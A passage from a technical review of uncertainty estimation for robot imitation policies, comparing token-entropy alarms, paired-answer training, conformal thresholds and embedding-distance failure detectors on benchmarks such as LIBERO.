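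Johnson and colleagues turn this into a training method. Their network predicts two independent answers to the same input, and it receives the first answer before it predicts the second. They call this "cheating", by analogy with a student who copies from a neighbour, since the first answer is useful only if the network did not already have the right distribution. Let p(y) be the predicted probability of an answer y, and p(y | y) the probability of getting y again after seeing it once. Their estimate of the squared error in p(y) is

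V = p(y) · [p(y | y) − p(y)].

For free-choice mugs, V = 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For one-sided mugs, V = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, which is the correct squared error because the true probability is 0.5 away from the prediction. V provably equals the expected squared error whenever the network is calibrated on pairs. The chance that the network produces an answer no demonstrator would have given is also guaranteed to be at most 1 − C on average, where C = p(y)/p(y | y). C is 1 for the free-choice mugs and 0.5 for the one-sided ones.

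They tested the ratio on a small language model that had to make true statements about digits of π. Many statements are true of each digit, such as that it is even or how it is spelled, so a true statement can have a low probability. For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, C was 0.53 for the statement that the digit is even and 0.09 for a spelling of "seven". These values are close to the shares of digits that are even and that are seven. Across the first 3,000 digits, the rate of false statements was generally slightly below 1 − C, as the theory predicts. Filtering statements by C gave a similar or lower error rate than filtering them by probability.

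Their test closest to robotics used Frozen Lake, a grid world in which an agent can take a shortcut across a lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the model could see it only half of the time. A model that only imitated them would cross at random when the patch was hidden. Johnson and colleagues trained the model on pairs of expert paths that shared the same patch, then rejected any path for which C differed from 1 by more than 0.05. The agent still took the shortcut when the patch was visible, but when it was hidden, the method rejected the crossings and kept only the paths around the lake. It did this without any unsafe crossings in the training data.

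Images with more than 50 human labels each made it possible to compare the estimates with the true error. The best model estimated an average squared error of 0.054, close to the actual 0.052. After part of each image was scrambled and extra classes were added, the estimate rose to 0.153 and the actual error to 0.150. An ensemble of eight networks gave an estimate of 0.014 both times, while its actual error rose from 0.053 to 0.148. Paired answers added information that disagreement between networks did not provide.

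Robot datasets rarely contain such pairs, since almost every camera image is unique. A laboratory could create them by putting the objects back in the same places for a second demonstrator, or by resetting a simulator to exactly the same state. Once two demonstrators choose different sides, their images differ, so each pair would have to be two whole trajectories from the same start, as in Frozen Lake. The demonstrators would also have to be independent. If the same person records both trajectories and always reaches left out of habit, the trajectories will agree even when both sides are good, and V will be too high.

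Ahdritz and colleagues mention that repeated answers are easier to get from a large model that teaches a smaller one, since engineers can query the teacher as often as they like. For a robot, these answers would show where the small policy falls short of the large one, but not where the large one lacks data.

Paired training also does not solve case C by itself. The guarantees apply only to new scenes from the same source as the training scenes, and a scene with a teapot does not come from that source. In the π test, the value C should never have exceeded 1, but in rare cases it reached 10,000 or more, mostly when the first answer was malformed and unlike anything in the training data. Pairs can show that a policy has misjudged familiar mugs, but for an unfamiliar object the network's prediction about pairs is as unconstrained as its prediction about single actions.

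### Training a network to output its own uncertainty

A designer without paired data might try to have the network output its epistemic uncertainty directly. The network would output a distribution Q over possible values of the probability of a left grasp, instead of a single value. A narrow Q would mean that the network has enough data, and a wide Q would mean that it does not.

Bengs and colleagues show that ordinary loss minimisation does not produce such reports. A common approach draws probabilities from Q, computes the usual loss for each and averages the results. With two mug demonstrations, one from each side, a Q spread evenly over all probabilities between 0 and 1 has an average loss of 1 nat per demonstration. A Q with all its weight on a probability of exactly one half has a loss of 0.69. The narrow Q would also have the lower loss after two thousand demonstrations, so training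 pushes the network to express full certainty regardless of how much data it has.

Adding a penalty that pulls Q towards a wide starting distribution prevents this collapse. With the right form of penalty, the result is ordinary Bayesian inference, in which Q combines the data with a prior, so the choice of prior influences how much uncertainty the network outputs. Bengs and colleagues see a deeper difficulty, which is that there is no "true" Q to check the network's Q against, because Q describes the learner's own state of knowledge. Predicted actions, by contrast, can be checked against demonstrations. Pair prediction avoids the problem because the pairs are observable, and a network that predicts them wrongly has a higher loss.

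### When aleatoric uncertainty turns out to be reducible

For the one-sided mugs, the usual definition makes the type of uncertainty depend on whether the crack in the handle is visible to the camera. If it is visible, more demonstrations could teach the policy to use it, so the uncertainty is epistemic. If it faces away from the camera, more demonstrations of the same kind will not help, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. Yet the demonstrators agree in both cases, and V is 0.25 in both. Johnson and colleagues count the hidden patch in Frozen Lake as something the model does not know, although extra paths would never make it visible. Their definition of epistemic uncertainty therefore covers whatever the demonstrators know and the policy does not. This is arguably closer to what an operator needs, because the robot fails half of the time in either case.

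Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty moves. In their example, two classes overlap when a model receives one measurement per object and separate completely when it receives a second. The second measurement removes the aleatoric uncertainty but makes the model harder to fit, which raises epistemic uncertainty until more data arrive. *JUCAL* (2026) likewise notes that people "sometimes" see aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible, although measuring additional features can reduce it.

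Giving a robot policy more information can remove entropy from its action distribution. When an object sits behind a box, equally often on the left and on the right, a second camera removes the 0.69 nats of entropy. If a demonstrator always waits nine frames before pushing, a policy that remembers the last ten frames can predict the push exactly, which removes the 0.33 nats. In Chan and Kao's experiment with four blocks and an instruction to move "the block", naming the colour would remove up to ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Even the choice at the ordinary mug might be predictable from the operator's identity, if some people always reach left and others always right.

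The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is still worth keeping for a robot monitor. Hüllermeier and Waegeman treat it as relative to a fixed setting, which includes the available inputs and the class of models. That is a reasonable basis for a monitor, because a deployed robot's cameras, memory and instruction format are usually fixed. They concede that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent that has to act immediately. It matters when the agent can decline, wait or request more data, and a robot with an alarm can do at least one of these.

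But removing aleatoric uncertainty does not always help the robot. Knowing the operator's identity would reduce entropy at the mug without making the robot more reliable, whereas the second camera at the box would reduce entropy and prevent failed reaches.

### Objections to the entropy measures

Even with the definitions settled, the formula may measure the wrong things. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls it arguably the most common entropy-based approach. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue that its terms are poor measures of what people use them to measure, though they do not dispute the mathematics.

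They object mainly that mutual information measures conflict between models more than ignorance. Suppose the data leave every probability of a left grasp from 0 to 1 equally plausible, which is the usual way to represent knowing nothing. The total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, of which 0.50 count as aleatoric and only 0.19 as epistemic. Two models that give left grasps probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 produce the same figures. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 0.69 only when half of the plausible models give left a probability of 1 and the other half give it 0. But someone who considers only those models plausible already knows that each mug has exactly one correct side, so they are not completely ignorant.

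The average entropy of the plausible models is also an unreliable estimate of the true aleatoric uncertainty, because those models may all be wrong. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the data. The randomness in the labels stayed the same, so the aleatoric estimate should have approached a constant from below. In three of four set-ups, it instead started high and fell as data were added, which means it included some of the epistemic uncertainty it is supposed to exclude.

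In a further experiment, similar to the teapot case, classifiers trained to tell upright rectangles from flat ones were shown irregular polygons. Total uncertainty was higher for the polygons under both methods tested. With an ensemble of ten networks, both the aleatoric and the epistemic parts increased. With a Laplace approximation, which samples plausible weights around a single trained network, almost all of the increase was in the epistemic part. How much of the uncertainty about an unfamiliar object counts as epistemic can therefore depend on how one generates the plausible models.

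Wimmer and colleagues question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to the total. Before any training, a good measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. If the two are on the same scale, subtracting one from the other gives an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, even if the demonstrators are evenly split between the two sides.

Ahdritz and colleagues answer part of this criticism by stating when the uncertainty estimates can be trusted. They call a predictor that outputs a mixture of distributions, as an ensemble does, "higher-order calibrated" if the mixture matches the mix of true distributions across all inputs that receive the same prediction. For the one-sided mugs, the mixture would have to be half (1, 0) and half (0, 1). When a predictor is calibrated in this way, its aleatoric estimate equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty over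 those inputs. Checking this property requires several answers per input, and the approximation improves with the square root of their number.

For some measures of uncertainty, two answers about the same mug are enough to separate the two kinds. One such measure is Brier entropy, which is based on 1 − Σp², the chance that two independent answers differ. This chance is 0.5 at the free-choice mugs and 0 at the one-sided mugs, while the total uncertainty, computed from the average prediction, is 0.5 for both. The rate at which pairs of demonstrators disagree therefore measures the aleatoric part directly, and the rest of the total is epistemic.

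*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further than Wimmer and colleagues and recommends replacing the two-way division. It argues that researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for at least four things: a model's uncertainty, the part of it that more data would remove, the accuracy of the model's predictions, and the spread in the data. On this account, mutual information is only an estimate of how far a model's entropy would fall with unlimited data, and the estimate can be far off when there is little data.

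The same paper reports that in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples people should label next, selecting by mutual information led to better models than selecting by total entropy. This happened even in set-ups where total entropy was the better estimate of the long-run reduction. The paper suggests that mutual information tracks how much the model will learn from the next few examples. That is a good reason to use it when choosing which demonstrations to collect, but weaker support for using it with a fixed alarm threshold, which depends on the size of the score as well as the ranking.

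The proposed replacement defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, given one's beliefs. This gives the variance if the loss is the squared error of a single guess, and the entropy if the loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability. For a grasp, the loss could be 0 if the object is lifted and 1 if it is not. A robot that knows it can lift the mug from either side then has an uncertainty of 0, even though its token entropy is 0.69 nats. At the box, where it has to guess between two sides, its uncertainty is 0.5. This definition matches what an operator cares about, but it requires beliefs about which grasps would work, and a demonstration shows only that the chosen grasp did.

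## False alarms at decision points

A robot that can lift a mug from either side has a token entropy of 0.69 nats at the moment of choosing, even though nothing is wrong (case B). Whether this triggers an alarm depends largely on which rollouts the engineers used to set the threshold. The alarm is not always false, because the choice of side sometimes matters.

### Entropy before and after the choice

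Suppose the hand starts 30 centimetres from the mug and every demonstrator first moved it straight ahead. The choice of side adds 0.69 nats of entropy before the hand turns, as soon as an action chunk extends past the point where the routes split.

This added entropy decreases as the hand moves to one side. If nine out of ten demonstrations that passed a point 1 centimetre left of centre continued to the left, the added entropy there is 0.33 nats. If 99 out of 100 did so at 2 centimetres, it is 0.06 nats.

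In *REALM*, Hagenow and Shah (2025) based a method for requesting human help on this pattern. The method forecasts 16 time steps of motion because two routes can diverge too slowly for the next action alone to reveal them. In a simulated navigation task, it recognised every junction before the robot reached it. They tested for early recognition because the variability collapses once the robot has taken a path.

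In *HiRO-Nav*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured action entropy along the routes of an agent that searches houses for objects and outputs its movements as text. About 30% of its actions had an entropy above 0.6, and few exceeded 0.7. If the unit is the nat, a near-even choice between two options would give about this much entropy. The high values often occurred at turns and near the target, where the agent had to decide whether to stop. Entropy was low between these points. But an agent choosing where to turn usually doesn't know which room contains the object, so some of these peaks may reflect hidden information rather than several good routes.

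### What a branch does to a constant threshold

The simplest conformal threshold is one number for the whole rollout. Suppose engineers record the peak score in each of 50 successful rollouts and accept false alarms in 10% of later successes. They multiply 50 + 1 by 0.9 and round the result, 45.9, up to 46. The threshold is the 46th smallest of the 50 peaks.

Suppose 30 of the rollouts pass a branch and peak close to 0.7 nats, while the 20 without a branch peak close to 0.2. The 20 low peaks come first in the ranking, so the 46th smallest is one of the branching peaks and the threshold is near 0.7. Someone then swaps the mug for a teapot, and the policy splits its probability 80–20 between the two sides. Its entropy peaks at 0.5 nats, below the threshold, so the monitor raises no alarm even if the grasp fails.

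If the engineers had recorded only mugs beside a wall, which can be grasped from only one side, the threshold would be near 0.2. The monitor would flag the teapot, but also every successful grasp of a mug in the open. The table compares these two situations with two others.

| 50 calibration rollouts | Later successes | Threshold (nats) | False alarms | Detects a peak of 0.5 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
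| 30 branch, 20 do not | Same mix | about 0.7 | 10% | No | Holds |
| None branch | 60% branch | about 0.2 | 64% | Yes | Broken |
| 30 branch, 20 do not | All branch | about 0.7 | 16% | No | Broken |
| 4 branch, 46 do not | Same mix | about 0.2 | 10% | Yes | Holds |

When the calibration rollouts have the same mix as the later ones, the branches only reduce detection power, which the guarantee does not cover. Calibrating without branches and then deploying the robot where they are common breaks the guarantee, because the new successes no longer resemble those used for calibration. A smaller change in the mix can break it too. In the third row, the threshold is the 26th smallest of 30 branching peaks, so a new branching success exceeds it 5 times in 31, or 16% of the time.

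In the last row, the guarantee holds even though every branching success triggers an alarm, because it limits the average false alarm rate over all successes and only 8% of them branch. An operator who mostly handles mugs in the open would see a false alarm rate far above 10%.

Engineers often have to calibrate on some tasks and deploy on others. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* describes this as standard practice, although the guarantee does not cover it. In its experiments, the failure scores of successful rollouts looked similar on familiar and new tasks. Raw token entropy is less likely to stay similar across tasks, because a new task may offer more choices.

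A low threshold can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a robot passes a branch early in a rollout and drops the mug much later because of a weak grip. With a threshold of 0.2 nats, the detector raises an alarm at the branch, and a simple evaluation would count that alarm as an early warning of the drop. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* avoids most such errors by counting only alarms at or after the moment human annotators saw the failure begin.

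The 2025 experiments of Römer and colleagues gave results similar to the first row, but with a different score, called STAC. It compares the action chunks that a policy generates at consecutive steps, over the period in which they overlap. Just before the choice, half of the sampled chunks go left, and just after it, nearly all of them do. STAC therefore jumps at the choice, although the policy was right at both steps.

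With a constant threshold, STAC detected only 9% of failures when a robot sorted blocks, 35% when it stacked them and 49% when it pushed a T-shaped block. It also flagged 14%, 4% and 7% of successes, respectively. All three tasks allow several ways to act. When a robot pushed a chair under a table, STAC detected every failure and flagged 25% of successes. Römer and colleagues attribute STAC's difficulties to the multiple modes. The results are consistent with that explanation, but the tasks also differ in other ways, and the chair task had only 20 test rollouts.

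### Thresholds that change during a rollout

If successful rollouts tend to have high entropy at a particular moment, the threshold can be higher at that moment and lower elsewhere. *Foresight* (2026) gives a formula for such a threshold:

δ_t = μ_t + q̂ σ_t.

Here μ_t is the average score of the calibration rollouts at time t, and σ_t measures how much their scores vary at that time. Each rollout has a largest value of (score − μ_t)/σ_t over time, and q̂ is the quantile of these largest values that matches the tolerated false-alarm rate. *SAFE* and *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) use the same kind of time-varying band.

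Suppose 60% of the calibration rollouts pass a branch, always at chunk 10, with an entropy of 0.7 nats. At all other chunks the entropy averages 0.1 nats with a standard deviation of 0.05, and calibration gives q̂ = 3, so the threshold away from the branch is 0.1 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.25 nats. If the robot struggles to lift the mug at chunk 20 and the entropy rises to 0.5 nats, the monitor raises an alarm, whereas a monitor with a constant threshold of 0.7 nats would have missed the problem.

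At chunk 10, the average entropy is 0.46 nats and the standard deviation is 0.29, which puts the threshold at about 1.3 nats. The entropy of a choice between two sides is at most 0.69 nats, so the monitor cannot flag it. If the teapot also produces its entropy at chunk 10, the monitor will miss that too. A time-varying threshold accounts for when entropy occurs but not for what causes it, so it cannot distinguish case B from case D when both occur at the same point in the task.

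The advantage disappears when the timing varies. Suppose every rollout passes a branch that is equally likely to fall in any of 20 chunks. At each chunk, one rollout in 20 has an entropy of 0.7 nats and the others have 0.1, which gives an average of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.131. Every rollout's peak lies 4.36 standard deviations above the average, so q̂ is 4.36. The threshold is 0.13 + 4.36 × 0.131, or 0.7 nats, at every chunk.

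Römer and colleagues compared thresholds for a detector that raises an alarm only if both the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its actions are spread out. A constant threshold detected 59% of failures and flagged 13% of successes, while a time-varying band detected 72% and flagged 16%. A simpler time-varying threshold, which treats each time step separately and has no guarantee, detected 91% and flagged 35%. They link the extra false alarms to rollouts in which the policy does subtasks in a different order or at a different pace. Time-varying thresholds are therefore poorly suited to tasks like sorting and stacking, in which the policy can choose the order.

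### Entropy alarms in two experiments

Karli and colleagues tested a conformal entropy threshold on a robot arm in a toy kitchen, using a π0-FAST policy they had fine-tuned for the arm. They recorded 40 rollouts under familiar conditions for each of four tasks, such as lifting a carrot and putting corn in a pot. An expert marked a step as needing help if the proposed motion did not contribute to the task. The threshold limited missed calls for help but did not limit false alarms.

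On these step labels, the threshold had a precision of 0.32, a recall of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.48. These figures imply that about 27% of steps needed help and that the monitor raised an alarm on about 64% of the steps that did not. A monitor that never asked for help would have had an accuracy of about 0.73. Alarms at random steps would have had a precision of about 0.27, so using entropy improved precision only slightly.

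The same threshold raised at least one alarm in every rollout, including all the successful ones. Karli and colleagues also calibrated a threshold on the highest entropy in each rollout. This threshold predicted the outcome with an accuracy of 0.74 under familiar conditions, so the peaks contained some information about failure. With new object positions and unseen objects, its accuracy fell to 0.59, below the 0.63 achieved by calling every rollout a failure. A small classifier they trained on the sequence of token scores did much better on the step labels, with an accuracy of 0.89 under familiar conditions.

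This experiment does not show whether branching caused the false alarms, because Karli and colleagues did not count the ways people had demonstrated each task or compare steps at a branch with other steps. Branching is also unlikely to explain most of the alarms. Lifting a carrot involves few choices, and each should raise entropy only briefly, yet about two-thirds of the harmless steps triggered an alarm. Loose motion through open air may be a better explanation, since it can keep entropy high for much longer.

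*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenVLA on four groups of simulated LIBERO tasks. Successful rollouts contained stretches of high entropy, which the paper attributes to harmless noise and small adjustments. Many failed rollouts had low entropy most of the time, with brief peaks near the start of the failure. Entropy averaged over a whole rollout had a ROC-AUC of 85% on tasks that vary the spatial arrangement, but only 47%, slightly worse than chance, on long tasks with several stages.

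Although averaging can hide a short peak, Tang and colleagues found that a rollout's average entropy detected failures better than its highest entropy or the mean of its top 5% of values, because successful rollouts had brief peaks too. This is a problem for a constant conformal threshold, which compares these peaks.

One remedy was to average entropy over a sliding window and take the highest window average. With a window of 70 steps, the ROC-AUC on the long tasks rose from 47% to 70%. Very short windows worked less well. A branch that raises entropy by 0.69 nats for three steps adds only 0.03 nats to a 70-step average, while a robot that struggles for several seconds adds much more. A window should therefore suppress brief branches, though it would also suppress an equally brief error. Part of the improvement may come from rollout length, since failed LIBERO attempts run to the time limit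 and so contain more windows, which raises the chance of a high maximum.

Tang and colleagues do not isolate branching either. In one of their long tasks, the robot puts two moka pots on a stove and could start with either, but they report a single ROC-AUC for all the long tasks together. A clean test would be to train the same policy twice, once on demonstrations of one way to do a task and once on demonstrations of two ways, and compare the false alarms.

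### When an alarm at a branch is justified

Evaluations usually count an alarm as false if the rollout succeeds. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on monitoring flow-matching policies, argues that many such alarms reveal flaws in the simulator's success criterion. For example, a simulator that checks only a mug's final position would accept a rollout in which the robot knocked the mug over and then picked it up. There are further reasons to doubt that an alarm at a branch is false.

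The policy may switch sides between chunks. Suppose it samples a side afresh with each chunk and moves the hand 1 centimetre that way, and the choice is settled only when the hand is 3 centimetres from the centre. A policy that kept to its first choice would need three chunks, but one that sampled left or right with equal probability each time would need nine on average, because a random walk takes an average of k² steps to get k steps from where it started. If the hand also moves forward with each chunk, it may hit the mug before the policy has settled on a side. In practice, a step to one side makes the next more likely to go the same way, so a good policy should settle in fewer than nine chunks on average.

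Tang and colleagues tried to detect this kind of unsteady motion by giving more weight to a token's entropy when the corresponding command had just reversed direction, for instance from left to right. This improved the ROC-AUC on all four groups of tasks, but by at most 4 percentage points. When they used an automatic search to set the weights, reversals received more weight on two groups and steady motion received more on the other two. The evidence that reversals make entropy more informative is weak. A reversal could just as well come from a small correction as from wavering between two grasps.

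Even a policy that commits at once may commit to the wrong object. *Body and Soul* (2026) examined 193 of the 893 failed rollouts of the policy Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on the RoboCasa365 benchmark. It estimates that the robot chose the wrong target in 24% of failures and lost track of the task's order or progress in another 19%. The audit did not include entropy, so some of these choices may have been confident ones that an entropy alarm would miss. Still, it shows that choosing between objects is a common point of failure for robots.

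High entropy can also mark a moment when more computation would help. Zhao and colleagues let their navigation agent reason in text before acting only when its entropy was above 0.6. This raised its success rate from 49.5% to 59.5%, which could not have happened if the options had been equally good at all of these moments. Reasoning at every fifth step worked equally well, at 60.0%, but used twice as much text, and reasoning at every step lowered success to 21%. The entropy threshold therefore saved computation, but it did not identify moments where reasoning was uniquely valuable.

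### Asking a question or collecting data

Responding to an alarm can take a person little effort or a lot. At a junction, they may only need to press a button for left or right. Hagenow and Shah estimate how much spread would remain in the robot's planned motions after each possible kind of help, and penalise the kinds that take more effort. If the planned motions form two tight groups, choosing a group leaves little spread, so the robot asks for a choice. If they are scattered, a choice would still leave a large spread, so the robot asks the person to steer.

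Hagenow and Shah compared a method that chose between kinds of help with an alarm based on action variance, which always prompted the person to steer. Ten participants supervised a robot that fitted a workpiece into a holder and dropped it in one of two bins. The method that chose between kinds of help took less time and less input, and seven of the ten preferred it. Hagenow and Shah had found it hard to set a variance threshold that reliably detected the choice of bin without causing unnecessary requests elsewhere.

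The robot in this study had no camera, and only the participant could see the colour that determined the correct bin. Its uncertainty therefore resembled that of the robot reaching behind a box, where only one side is correct on any attempt. The study does not test how people would react to questions about two equally good grasps. Hagenow and Shah acknowledge that their method may ask for help unnecessarily when the demonstrations contain several valid paths. They still consider the method useful in such cases because it keeps the required input small.

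The user may also want one particular option. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot trained to put a cup in either of two bins, labelled "clean" and "dirty". If the instruction is to move the cup to "a bin", a policy trained on both options can place the cup perfectly and still choose the bin the user didn't want. The robot can learn which bin the user wants by asking, but not from more demonstrations. If the policy cannot place the cup in the requested bin, asking does not help and the robot needs new data.

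The system is designed to distinguish these situations by what the actions would achieve. It samples ten action sequences from the policy and predicts the outcome of each with a world model, a network that generates future camera images. A vision-language model describes the outcomes in words and, given the instruction, assigns a probability to each distinct outcome and to "none of the above". Conformal prediction then sets the probability threshold for keeping an option, so that the kept options include all the correct ones at least 85% of the time.

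Suppose the cut-off is 0.3. For "move the cup to a bin", the left and right bins might get probabilities of 0.5 and 0.45. Both are above the cut-off, so the robot asks which one the user means. For "put it in the dirty bin", the right bin might get 0.9, and the robot proceeds. If none of the ten sequences reaches the dirty bin, "none of the above" should get most of the probability. The robot then asks a person to take over and correct it, and the corrections train a small additional network.

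The robot received 20 ambiguous instructions for the cup. The policy alone succeeded in 35% of trials, and a version that selected among sampled actions without calibration succeeded in 50%. The version with calibration and questions succeeded in 65%, and in 80% after training on the human corrections. The uncalibrated version carried out an action that failed in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for the version that asked questions. With only 20 trials, each accounts for 5 percentage points, but the drop from eight such errors to two is substantial.

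Yuan and colleagues also compared their system with one that requests a takeover whenever several policies disagree about the next action. In the cup task, people had to intervene in 6% of steps with their system and 16% with the disagreement-based one. When the robot inserted a table leg into one of two holes, the rates were 5% and 26%. The researchers argue that uncertainty about low-level actions is often irrelevant to success, since there are many good ways to grasp a cup.

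These decisions could not have been based on token entropy alone, because it can be equally high whether the robot needs an answer or new data. Asking about every ambiguity is not ideal either. The evaluation counts a question about "a bin" as correct, but someone who gives that instruction may not care which bin the robot uses.

The approach also relies on the world model. Yuan and colleagues assume that its predictions match what will happen and that the descriptions are accurate. They trained the model on 350 trajectories per task. For a teapot that appears in none of them, the predicted images could show a successful grasp that would fail in reality. If all ten sampled sequences also agreed, the robot would proceed without asking a question or requesting data.

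## Low entropy in unfamiliar situations

Entropy alarms can also miss gaps in the training data. In case C, the policy encounters a teapot that appeared in no demonstration and puts nearly all its probability on one grasp, so the monitor raises no alarm.

### How a policy becomes confident about something new

The network's last step turns each token's score, called a logit, into a probability. For a choice between left and right, the probability of a left grasp depends only on z, the left logit minus the right logit, and equals 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

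Suppose the network computes this gap from a single feature x, which measures how far a handle sticks out to the left, and training has produced z = 2x. The mugs in the demonstrations have x between −1 and 1. For a mug with x = 1, the gap is 2, the policy gives the left side 88%, and the entropy is 0.37 nats. A teapot with a larger handle might have x = 3. The gap is then 6, the left side gets 99.8%, and the entropy is 0.02 nats. The policy is more confident about the teapot than about any mug in the demonstrations, although it was never trained on teapots.

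The training loss cannot correct this because no training example has x above 1. A different teapot might have x = 0, which would give an even split and an entropy of 0.69 nats (case D). The entropy depends on where the new object falls on features the network learned from mugs, and not directly on the number of teapots in the data. A real network has thousands of features, but its last layer usually adds them up in the same way, so a few unusually strong ones can push one token's probability close to 1.

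The policy has no token for "none of these", so its probabilities must add up to 1 over the available tokens even if every action would fail. Designers could penalise confidence on images from outside the dataset, but they would have to choose those images, and the robot might still encounter something unlike any of them, such as a teapot.

### When the familiar scene scores higher

The teapot's low entropy is a bigger problem when combined with branching in familiar scenes. The mug in the open has an entropy of 0.69 nats and the teapot with the large handle has 0.02, so the familiar scene looks more uncertain than the unfamiliar one. A threshold between the two values flags only the mug, and any threshold low enough to flag the teapot also flags the mug.

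Rescaling the entropy doesn't help, because any increasing function keeps the scores in the same order. An alarm that went off at low entropy instead would flag the teapot, but it would also flag the mug beside the wall, where the entropy is 0.

The ROC-AUC of raw entropy, given earlier as ½ + (d − b)/2, can then fall below 50%, which is worse than chance. For example, if entropy is high in 60% of familiar attempts (b) and 40% of unfamiliar ones (d), the ROC-AUC is 40%.

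### Ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing

A similar problem was known in image classifiers before it came up in VLAs. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on Dirty-MNIST, which adds ambiguous digits to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A generative network makes the ambiguous digits by blending its internal codes for two real ones (*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2025). An image halfway between a 4 and a 9, for example, has two reasonable labels. The unfamiliar images came from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures that the classifiers never saw in training.

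A clean digit corresponds to case A, an ambiguous digit to case B, and a picture of clothing to case C or D. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the entropy of the clothing pictures overlapped heavily with that of the ambiguous digits, so entropy could not separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The overlap suggests that many clothing pictures had raised entropy, so the experiment illustrates the confusion of B with D at least as much as the low entropy of case C.

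This test is informative because it includes ambiguous digits (case B). With clean digits alone, entropy could look like a good detector of unfamiliar images. Robot demonstrations with several valid grasps are more like Dirty-MNIST than like MNIST. Mukhoti and colleagues could separate ambiguous digits from unfamiliar images by how densely the training data filled the network's feature space, but only with a network they had constrained for this purpose. The same measure failed with two ordinary architectures.

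### Token entropy and embedding distance in SAFE

*SAFE* contains one of the most detailed comparisons of token entropy with other failure scores. It ran OpenVLA and π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, and averaged the results over three random splits of seven "seen" and three "unseen" tasks. The unseen tasks were new to the failure detector but not to the policies, which had both already been fine-tuned on LIBERO.

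Four of the scores came from token probabilities. Two used the entropy of each token's distribution, and two used −ln p, where p is the probability of the token the policy generated. In each pair, one score was the average over the tokens of a step and the other was the highest value. A rollout's score was the highest score among its steps.

*SAFE* compared these with distances between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers inside the network, taken here from the final layer, just before token probabilities are calculated. The researchers stored embeddings from successful and failed rollouts, then scored each new step by its distance from the successful set minus its distance from the failed set. They measured distance in several ways, including Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how the stored embeddings vary, and the average distance to the nearest stored embeddings. The table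 gives ROC-AUC in per cent.

| Score | OpenVLA, seen | OpenVLA, unseen | π0-FAST, seen | π0-FAST, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 45 | 50 | 51 | 59 |
| Highest entropy | 53 | 53 | 47 | 63 |
| Average −ln p | 44 | 52 | 52 | 58 |
| Highest −ln p | 50 | 54 | 61 | 69 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 62 | 59 | 94 | 84 |
| Nearest embeddings, straight-line distance | 66 | 55 | 92 | 84 |
| Nearest embeddings, angular distance | 67 | 69 | 92 | 85 |
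| Variance of ten sampled actions | 63 | 65 | 77 | 75 |

All four token scores were close to chance for OpenVLA. They were somewhat better for π0-FAST on the unseen tasks, where the highest −ln p reached 69%. The three embedding distances in the table did far better with π0-FAST, at 84% to 94%, but scored only 55% to 69% with OpenVLA.

π0-FAST calculates its token probabilities from the same final layer, but the entropy contained little of that layer's information about failure. The comparison favours the distances, though, because only they had access to labelled failures. The OpenVLA results also show that labelled embeddings don't guarantee a good detector. In another simulated benchmark, with a version of π0, Mahalanobis distance had a ROC-AUC of 88% on seen tasks and 53% on unseen ones.

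The token scores were not trained on the seen tasks, so the difference between seen and unseen tasks means little for them. Yet for π0-FAST, the highest token entropy had a ROC-AUC of 47% on one group and 63% on the other. With only ten tasks and three splits, the choice of tasks seems to matter a lot, so a ROC-AUC of 45% is weak evidence that the ranking is really reversed.

### What a result near chance can mean

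At least three problems could produce a ROC-AUC of 50%.

The formula can give 50% because of either false alarms or missed novelty. If every rollout passes a branch with high entropy, b and d are both 100%. If the policy is confident everywhere, including in unfamiliar scenes, both are 0. With a threshold of 0.3 nats, the monitor would raise an alarm in every rollout in the first case and in none in the second.

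Averaging over tokens could also hide a useful signal. An even split between two grasps at one token in a chunk of 30 adds only 0.02 nats to the average. A successful rollout would still get a higher score if the other 29 tokens each had 0.05 nats more entropy because the arm was moving loosely through open air.

Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because using the highest entropy instead of the average still reached only 53% with OpenVLA. However, the highest value can come from a single harmless peak.

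*SAFE* tested whether scores predict failure, not whether they detect missing data. Even in a familiar task, a robot can drift into positions that no demonstration covered. Success and failure labels alone can't show how often case C occurs. Researchers would need to label each scene by how well the demonstrations cover it and by how many ways people acted there.

### Later tests of token entropy

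Two later papers repeated the comparison and found token entropy no more useful. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* tested OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, where the policy succeeded in 51% of attempts, and set alarm thresholds by conformal prediction. Random alarms would have a balanced accuracy of 50%. Average entropy scored 51% on seen tasks and 49% on unseen ones, and highest entropy scored 51% and 52%.

The paper averaged its results over tolerated false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. At a balanced accuracy of 50%, a detector that flagged 20% of successes would catch only 20% of failures. Embedding distances did better on seen tasks but lost much of their advantage on unseen ones. Balanced accuracy fell from 67% to 51% for Mahalanobis distance, and from 76% to 64% for angular distance to the nearest embeddings.

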